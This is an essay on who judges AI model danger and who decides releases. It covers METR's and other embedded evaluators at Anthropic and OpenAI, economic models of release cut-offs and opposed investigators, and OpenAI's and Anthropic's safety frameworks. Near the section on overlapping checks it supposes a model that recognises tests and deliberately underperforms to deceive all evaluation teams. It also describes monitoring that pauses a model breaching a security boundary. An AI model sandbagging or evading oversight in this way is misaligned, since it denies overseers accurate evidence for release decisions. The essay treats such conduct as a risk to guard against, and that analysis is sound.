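METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out a similar check from outside in 2026. In February, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they were no longer informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

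METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reviewer can thus accept a company's determination and still tell the company that its justification is inadequate. But METR's review appeared in May, after the model was already in public use. An internal auditor could have raised the missing answer and the small sample before the release.

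### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, though the company can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

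METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

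METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

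METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions freely and tell readers which ones depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give it the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

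Inside access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the data there that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was close to the truth but hid how narrow the margin was, which matters in any decision about a threshold.

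METR has no power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The criticism is fair if METR is supposed to restrain Anthropic, but less so if its job is to inform the public, which its disclosures about the redactions did.

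### The four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

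Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its conditions in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides each access request. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the most capable models exist inside the company first.

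The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. This resembles an internal auditor's direct access to the board. Transluce cannot halt a release, but the committee can require OpenAI to do so.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Its paper, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI supplies the computing power and tools for the tests. It can request redactions of confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The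 details of an employee's warning might therefore never become public, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

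OpenAI can ask its assessors to redact material or delay publication. None of the four has the job of stopping a training run or a release. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so for now none of the assessors is mainly checking whether OpenAI correctly judged if a model had crossed a capability threshold.

### Letting outsiders make the determination

Internal auditors work for the company, and embedded assessors depend on its goodwill. Both can criticise a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but managers can ignore the criticism. A company could go further and let an outside body make that decision. Executives would still choose the response, but they could no longer avoid an expensive one by finding that the model was safe enough.

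The rule-out standard would also give the company a reason to share sensitive evidence. At present, Anthropic loses little by redacting evidence from METR's reports. If an outside body had to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, withholding any evidence from that body would make a favourable finding less likely. The body could keep the evidence confidential.

Outside assessors would need to be working inside the company well before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks can arise during internal use, and because much depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. The assessors would also need access that the company could not withdraw, which would probably require a law. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)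 proposes legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators. Assessors with a legal right of access could refuse to approve a finding without risking that access, though the right alone would not give them the final say.

The most obvious objection is that every additional organisation with access to weights or security details is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and others later tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. Clean rooms on the company's premises would reduce this risk but leave the company in control of the equipment and entry to them, so the outsiders would need a way to complain to somebody who could overrule the company.

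Speed is a harder problem. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and even a rapid review takes six to eight. An outside body that began work only when a model was finished could hold up every release, or give in to pressure and rush. It could save time by following models through training and concentrating on those near a threshold. The company could also apply the stronger safeguards while it waited, which would add expense but keep a slow decision from being dangerous.

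A shortage of experts may be the tightest limit on outside assessment. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect decisions at both. More money would help, but developers want to hire the same people who can judge a frontier model. An assessor who hopes for a job at the company has a conflict of interest even if the company pays nothing for the assessment. OpenAI's pilot rules provide for cooling-off periods, which could reduce this conflict but also shrink a small pool of candidates.

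A company could begin with a more limited arrangement. It would need outside assessors to agree before concluding that a model close to a threshold had not crossed it, but it could conclude on its own that a model had crossed, because that conclusion leads to more protection. If the company and the assessors disagreed, the safeguards would stay in place while they gathered more evidence. The internal auditors would then check that the assessors had seen everything the company's own staff had seen.

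## What economic theory predicts when judging and deciding are separated

Suppose a company has a risk team or outside assessors judge whether a model is too dangerous, and lets its executives decide what to do about it. This can prevent a dangerous release when the executives would otherwise believe the model is safer than it is, because a better assessor can correct that belief. It has much less effect when they already judge the danger correctly and accept it because most of the harm would fall on other people.

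### The cut-off for holding a model back

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of H, and holding back a safe one causes a loss of D. The expected loss is then p × H from releasing and (1 − p) × D from holding back. Holding back has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than D/(D+H).

If, for illustration, D is 1 and H is 99, the cut-off is 1%. A company should therefore sometimes delay a model that is probably safe.

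A company does not bear all the harm it causes. Suppose it bears a tenth of the harm, H, through lawsuits and lost customers, but the whole cost of delay, D. Its cut-off is then D/(D+0.1H), or about 9.2%.

| Probability of danger | Expected cost of release to everyone | Expected cost of release to the company | Expected cost of holding back | Best for everyone | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
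| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Release | Release |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Hold | Release |
| 15% | 14.85 | 1.49 | 0.85 | Hold | Hold |

At 5%, the company gains by releasing a model that it should hold back for everyone's sake. Nobody has lied or misread a test.

The gap depends on who bears the cost of a delay as well as who bears the harm. If a delay costs users nine times as much as it costs the company, the total cost is 10, the cut-off for everyone rises to about 9.2%, and the disagreement disappears. But when customers move to a rival, for example, some of the company's losses are other people's gains. If the fear of losing customers doubled the company's cost of delay, its cut-off would rise to about 17%.

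Nobody can measure H well. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each success. They then compare the result with and without AI. For hacking, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other values themselves, as illustrations. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

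This uncertainty can hide a conflict of interest. An executive who honestly believes the harm would be 9.9 rather than 99 has the same 9.2% cut-off as one who believes it would be 99 but ignores nine-tenths of it. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell the two apart.

### What an honest assessor changes

Suppose the builders hope for a release and put the danger at 5%, but a careful reading of the evidence would put it at 15%. An honest assessor reports 15%, which is above even the company's own cut-off of 9.2%, so the executives hold the model back. But if the honest figure is 5%, the executives can believe the assessor and still release the model. An honest assessor therefore does not help when the danger is between 1% and 9.2%, as long as the executives keep their cut-off.

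The assessor's report could still help by raising what the executives stand to lose. A written warning might make a later lawsuit easier for plaintiffs to win, or make the executives more likely to be fired. At a 5% danger, the company would hold the model back if it expected to bear more than about 19% of the harm instead of 10%. A report that directors, regulators or courts can read later is more likely to have this effect than one that stays with the executives.

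Executives can also release a model only to vetted users. Suppose that this would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, but would mean a loss of 0.3 if the model was safe. At a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, limited access has the lowest expected loss for both the company and society as a whole, so their interests no longer conflict. At 10%, they conflict again, because holding the model back is now best for society while limited access is still best for the company.

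Such middle options can be valuable. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to analyse the release of models that can help both attackers and defenders. Across successive models, giving the new one to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. The right response therefore depends on more than the probability of danger, which is a good reason not to leave the whole decision to the assessor.

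The executives should still have to explain their choice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which analyses the release of model weights, recommends a memorandum that lists who would gain access under each option, the evidence for this, and what would reopen the decision. If the memorandum also recorded the assessor's estimate, a director could see whether the executives had rejected it or accepted it and applied a looser cut-off.

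### When the finding binds

A company could instead commit to holding a model back whenever the assessor finds it has crossed the threshold. The assessor's cut-off then matters more than the executives'. With the numbers above, the assessor should find that the model has crossed the threshold whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. This is a form of the rule-out standard. If the assessor instead had to believe the model was more likely dangerous than not, the cut-off would be 50%, much laxer than the company's own.

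At a 5% danger, the executives would still prefer to release the model. A finding of "not crossed" would save the company about 0.45, nearly half the cost of a needless delay. The executives could get that finding by choosing tests on which the model is likely to score badly, or by choosing the assessor. If qualified people's honest estimates of the danger range from 0.5% to 15%, an executive who appoints the assessor can get a favourable answer without asking anyone to lie.

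A company could also protect a release by changing how the threshold is worded. Anthropic once listed sophisticated hacking as a danger in its policy but said that the exact threshold was unclear. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the category without settling the question, though Anthropic continued to test for the ability. This does not show that Anthropic wanted to protect a release, but it meant that an assessor could no longer find that a model had crossed that threshold.

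Anterola and colleagues also argue that companies often rely on private tests, which makes their findings hard for outsiders to check, and that one company's weak threshold pressures others to match it. They propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, but would let each company be stricter. Within a company, a binding finding protects the public only if the executives do not also control the tests, the appointment of whoever makes the finding, and the wording.

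### Formal and real authority

Boards often have the right to overrule executives but seldom use it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

In their theory, a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its management, have to choose among several projects that look alike at first. Some of the projects are very bad, so neither side would choose one blindly. Each side can investigate, and it learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the board learns the facts, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it accepts management's proposal, because it expects to gain something from it and doesn't know of a better one.

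Suppose the board learns the facts 20% of the time and management 90% of the time. The board then makes its own choice in 20% of cases and accepts management's proposal in 72%. In the other 8%, neither side knows enough to act. Management therefore controls most decisions even though the board could overrule it every time.

Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will investigate less when they have too much to oversee or when a decision is urgent. Several superiors who share the benefit of investigating may also leave the work to one another. All of this could easily be true of a committee of part-time directors before a launch. Management may tell the board less if its interests differ widely from the board's, because a well-informed board would be more likely to overrule it. A board that takes the final decision from management could therefore be less well informed.

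The theory also gives a reason to let a risk team make the final determination: people investigate harder when nobody can overrule their conclusions. A risk team that expects executives to ignore its findings has little reason to run a slow and expensive study. But if the team has the final say, the company is bound by its decision even when the team is wrong. In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson argues that there is often an unavoidable trade-off between making the best use of information and giving people a reason to gather it.

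In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an uninformed board accepts management's proposal because it expects to be no worse off than if it did nothing. That assumption clearly fails for dangerous AI models, whose release could be catastrophic. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project would cause a loss. The board can then refuse to approve anything until management produces evidence that rules that project out. This is the rule-out standard again, and it gives even an uninformed board some real authority.

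Separating judging from deciding works only if the board can verify the evidence. Someone can check test logs for the board fairly easily, but a scientist's judgment that a novice would fail in the laboratory is harder to check. Investigators at an AI company also learn only part of the answer. After months of work, they may still see a 5% chance that the model is dangerous.

The theory also takes the board's aims as given. A board that cares only about the company's share of the harm will release the model at 5% however much it knows. Better information solves the problem only if the directors also care about harm to outsiders. Aghion and Tirole write about superiors and subordinates in general, while René Stulz and co-authors have a theory about bank risk committees.

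### Two opposed investigators

A neutral assessor has to look for evidence of both danger and safety. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue that two investigators on opposite sides, like the lawyers in a trial, can be better than one neutral assessor. In *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), Tirole sets out an early version of the argument with simple arithmetic.

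The argument can be applied to an AI company that, by default, limits a new model to vetted users. The company holds the model back if it sees only evidence of danger, releases it to everyone if it sees only evidence of safety, and keeps to the default if it sees both or neither. Each search takes effort worth K and has a 60% chance of finding something. The company cannot describe good evidence in advance, so it can reward investigators only according to the decision it reaches.

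A single investigator who looks only for danger has a 60% chance of changing the decision and earning the reward. Also looking for safety adds work and lowers that chance to 48%, because evidence on both sides cancels out. Tirole shows that if each search has more than a 50% chance of success, no payment based on the decision will get one person to do both. If the chance is 40%, the company can get one person to do both searches, but it must pay 6K on average for effort worth 2K.

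Now suppose the company hires two people and rewards each only if the decision goes that person's way. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the other person's fails, which happens 24% of the time if both search. A reward of about 4.2K is enough to cover the effort, so both search and the company sees the evidence on both sides.

An AI company already has people looking for evidence that its model is safe, because the builders want to release it. It may lack people whose job is to make the best case that the model has crossed the threshold. The theory supports setting up such a team, but someone else should decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also favours opposed parties, because in his analysis an arbitrator does better by hearing both sides than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is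 on average as well informed as the parties are.

Several assumptions behind this argument are doubtful in an AI company:

- **Pay depends only on the decision.** A company can also reward careful testing, for instance by checking that testers made every planned attempt. Tirole accepts that one investigator would be enough if the company could pay for each piece of evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, finds that partisans still cost less than impartial investigators when pay can depend on the information they provide.
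- **Investigators cannot invent or hide evidence.** Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, state this assumption explicitly. Testers can in fact stop elicitation early or leave an awkward result out of a report. Tirole warns that if advocates can hide evidence, the decision may stay at the default too often.
- **The person who decides wants what is best for everyone.** An executive with a 9.2% cut-off does not, and may release the model after hearing an excellent case against it.
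- **Both sides are equally likely to find evidence.** The builders usually have more staff, computing power and knowledge of the model than anyone who opposes them.

The order in which advocates search for evidence also matters. If two advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other may give up unless the company also pays something for the default decision. Beniers and colleagues show that it costs less to have one side search first and the other respond. This takes longer or produces less evidence, so a company with a launch date may not want to do it.

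Adding a second investigator can make the first less willing to disclose evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies people who can hide evidence but cannot lie about it. Suppose a tester would risk a promotion by reporting a bad result. If another team is also investigating, the tester can expect that team's evidence to bring the decision-maker closer to the truth anyway, so reporting seems less worth the risk. The decision-maker can sometimes end up worse informed than with one investigator, even if the two investigators have opposing interests.

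The effect reverses if hiding evidence is difficult or risky, because a tester who expects another team to correct a misleading impression gains less by creating one. Before relying on competing teams, a company should therefore keep full logs, protect people who report bad results and punish omissions.

A company could also keep a neutral investigator and limit its own discretion, for example by fixing a minimum response in advance. Palumbo, who compares legal systems, finds that tight rules work well with an unbiased investigator, and that the better arrangement depends on how likely a search is to find anything.

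### Several checks with the same weakness

If one check is unreliable, a company can add more. Suppose three teams examine each model, and each team misses 20% of the models that have crossed the threshold. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of those models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would be missed by all three.

If there is also a 10% chance of a shared flaw that defeats all three teams, such as faulty test software they all use, the joint miss rate is about 10.7% (10% plus 0.8% of the remaining 90%). A fourth team with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 10.1%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to about 5.8%.

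Whether the checks are independent can change the decision. Suppose the company begins with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, all three teams clear it, and they never raise false alarms. If the checks are independent, the probability falls to about 0.2%, well below the 1% cut-off. With the possible shared flaw, it falls only to about 2.6%, so the company should still hold the model back. Directors who wrongly treat the checks as independent would approve the release, and executives with a 9.2% cut-off would approve it either way.

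These figures assume that one team's warning is enough to hold the model back. If all three teams had to warn, independent checks would miss about 49% of crossings. But acting on any single warning causes more needless delays. If each team wrongly flags 10% of safe models, at least one of three independent teams will flag about 27% of them.

Different checks on an AI model can easily share a flaw. The teams running them may use the same questions, rely on the same report from the model's builders, or test the same version of the model without drawing out its full abilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how techniques for making AI systems safe can likewise fail for the same reasons. It recommends prioritizing techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do.

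If the teams also relied on one another, as the three lines of defence in a bank can, and each missed 40% of crossings instead of 20%, all three would miss 6.4%, eight times as many as before, even without a shared flaw. Giving each team its own tests and software would remove some common weaknesses. But a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms could still deceive all of them, so at least one team should use a different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal workings.

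## Who decides under the developers' published rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let management decide both whether a model is too dangerous and how to respond. OpenAI does the most to separate the two decisions. A group of safety leaders assesses the model and the chief executive decides the response, but the chief executive also appoints the group. OpenAI's stronger protection is a committee of directors that can halt a release. It has broad formal powers but may lack the staff to use them well.

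### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's own staff design and run most of the tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over how the company now organises these staff. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. This gives each risk an owner, as Campos and colleagues recommend, but Constantin argues that no single team now has an overall view of the risks.

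The evidence goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In section 3.3 of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that the group can "determine" that a model has crossed a threshold and then "recommend" safeguards. Under this wording, the group itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold but only advises on the response.

Appendix B, which sets out who decides what, gives the group less protection. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI does not explain what happens if the chief executive disagrees with a determination. The determination might stand under section 3.3, so that the chief executive would have to accept the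 risk knowingly, but Appendix B apparently allows the chief executive to decide otherwise.

OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence to its rules that lets leadership choose how to respond to the group's finding but not change it. The group would then have more reason to investigate thoroughly, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts, and the board would have a record of any decision to release a model despite the finding.

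The group also has little independence from the chief executive. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for renewable one-year terms, so a member who blocks a valuable release may not be reappointed. The chair makes any final decision needed, so a chair who favours release could overrule worried colleagues. The members are leaders at the company, so their careers depend on the people whose plans they assess. They have more freedom to gather evidence, since they can order further research or ask for an independent expert opinion.

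The same group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI asks it to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for choosing safeguards, because needless disruption wastes money. But the group also determines whether the model is dangerous, and its members may find it hard to set aside concerns about disruption when they make that judgment.

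The group seems to have the final say in approving threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and in deciding whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. It can only recommend changes to the framework itself to leadership. The chief executive can therefore change a threshold as well as decide what to do when a model crosses it.

OpenAI's leadership could also lower the required safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without them. The company would first have to rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders could object after the announcement, but OpenAI itself would judge the effect of a change that could save it money.

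Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. Above management, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require the committee to approve each determination before a launch.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It serves as OpenAI's published safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

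The two frameworks overlap a good deal. The newer one has three tiers of danger, and for hacking and biology its second and third tiers closely follow the older one's High and Critical thresholds. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, and includes any risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

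In the newer framework, OpenAI confirms that it has applied the rule-out standard but does not name anyone who makes the determination. The section on responsibility is under a page long and refers readers to Appendix B of the older framework for more detail.

That section does make one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, legally responsible for complying with SB 53 and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the EU's Code. The Irish company's directors formally oversee risk for EU purposes, and the Code allows a board to hold that role. But they may have little practical influence over a launch that the parent company's executives have decided on, unless they get the evidence early and can delay the European release.

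OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the newer framework. They present any material change to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI does not specify whether "oversight" means approval or only a chance to comment.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign led by lawyers and AI policy advocates who have opposed parts of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework lacks the commitment to stop developing a model with Critical abilities, applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released, and does not itself give the Safety Advisory Group the job of making determinations. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its legal framework, so the campaigners worry that OpenAI may face lighter consequences for breaking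 its stronger promises if it leaves them in the Preparedness Framework.

Some of these differences are smaller than the campaigners suggest. They object that under the newer framework OpenAI only "may" consult outside experts, but the older one also leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion, because it uses outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. The reference to Appendix B also restores the Safety Advisory Group's role, though a regulator might find a reference to another document harder to enforce than a plain statement of who decides.

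### The rewrite since August 2026

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. It had not done so by August 2026, when it found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore had to improvise its safeguards. The framework required a halt until the company had specified safeguards, but without agreed standards, executives had to decide which ones were good enough while they had a valuable model waiting.

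On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, the campaigners noted that the framework still did not mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a company, or that the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release.

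The August announcement did include a new rule about who can halt work. If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule leaves the decision to staff who can act at once, which works in an emergency because a pause of a few hours causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Withholding a finished model is far more disruptive, and OpenAI has not given staff a similar power to do that.

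In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Both reviews schedule a determination before customers see the model. They will separate the two powers only if OpenAI also says who conducts them and whether an executive can reject the result.

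### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the company, including the sole power to appoint its directors.

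The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee's powers in the most detail:

- **Approval.** A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- **Halting a release.** The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below the relevant threshold.
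- **Purpose.** On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- **Information.** The committee's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get.
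- **Resources.** The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The second of these powers partly makes up for the weakness of the Safety Advisory Group. If the chief executive persuades the group that a model has not crossed the threshold, the committee can still block the release without having to prove otherwise. The condition about purpose addresses the problem that better information cannot solve, because a director who may consider only the mission should use the cut-off that is best for everyone rather than the looser one that suits the company.

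These powers are clearest for releases. The agreement does not expressly mention halting a training run or stopping employees from using a model, although the right to approve safety and security actions may cover both. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security action. This is a large gap in the public rules, since a model can do harm before it is released.

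The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out similar conditions and calls the committee a "critical decision maker". Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistaken determination, wanted a stronger response, or just needed more time to read.

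### Who sits on the committee and who works for it

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the campaigners found that Kolter was the only one who did not. In principle, the others must restrain the company as nonprofit directors while helping it succeed as company directors. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train them on these duties every year.

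The overlap also weakens the condition about resources. If the committee asked for twenty researchers and the company refused, the nonprofit's board would decide, and nearly all its members would also be directors of the company that had to pay for them.

OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director besides the committee's chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Their experience with regulated banks could be useful, but their companies are OpenAI customers and may want early access to the strongest models.

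On September 9 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He meets the condition if he stays off the company's board. He also has the technical knowledge that part-time directors often lack. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Since he said this publicly when he joined, he is unlikely to approve every launch as a formality.

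The campaigners found no public sign that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive. When asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". His answer may not describe how he sees the committee, but it seems at odds with an agreement that gives a committee of the nonprofit the power to block the company's releases.

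The committee's lack of staff matters more than the overlap in one respect. A committee that gets all its evidence from the company can stop a launch it already doubts, but it cannot easily discover that a reassuring report rests on a poor test. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has formal authority without much real authority. The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in late 2026 may help, since at least one of them will send the committee a full report. A few permanent researchers who answered to the committee could give it a full report on every model.

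### Anthropic's earlier and current rules

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the most explicit rule about who decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold. If its staff concluded that a model was still below the next threshold, they sent a report on its capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two made the final decision about the threshold and also decided whether to release the model. OpenAI's framework partly separates these two powers.

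The rule's advantage was that everyone knew who was accountable. Before going ahead, the two executives also had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the board. The directors and trustees therefore had a chance to object, but the executives did not need their consent.

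A second signature adds little protection if both people have the same interests. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He knew the models extremely well, but he also helped lead the research that produced them. Under the three lines model, he was a first-line executive in what looks like a second-line job, an arrangement the EU's Code advises against.

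Anthropic's board had more control over the rules than over individual decisions. The two executives could propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, unless the board intervenes.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, changed what the executives have to decide. The earlier version tied specific safeguards to each threshold. Under the newer one, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The thresholds remain, but a company that concludes the overall risk is low has less need to settle whether a model has crossed one.

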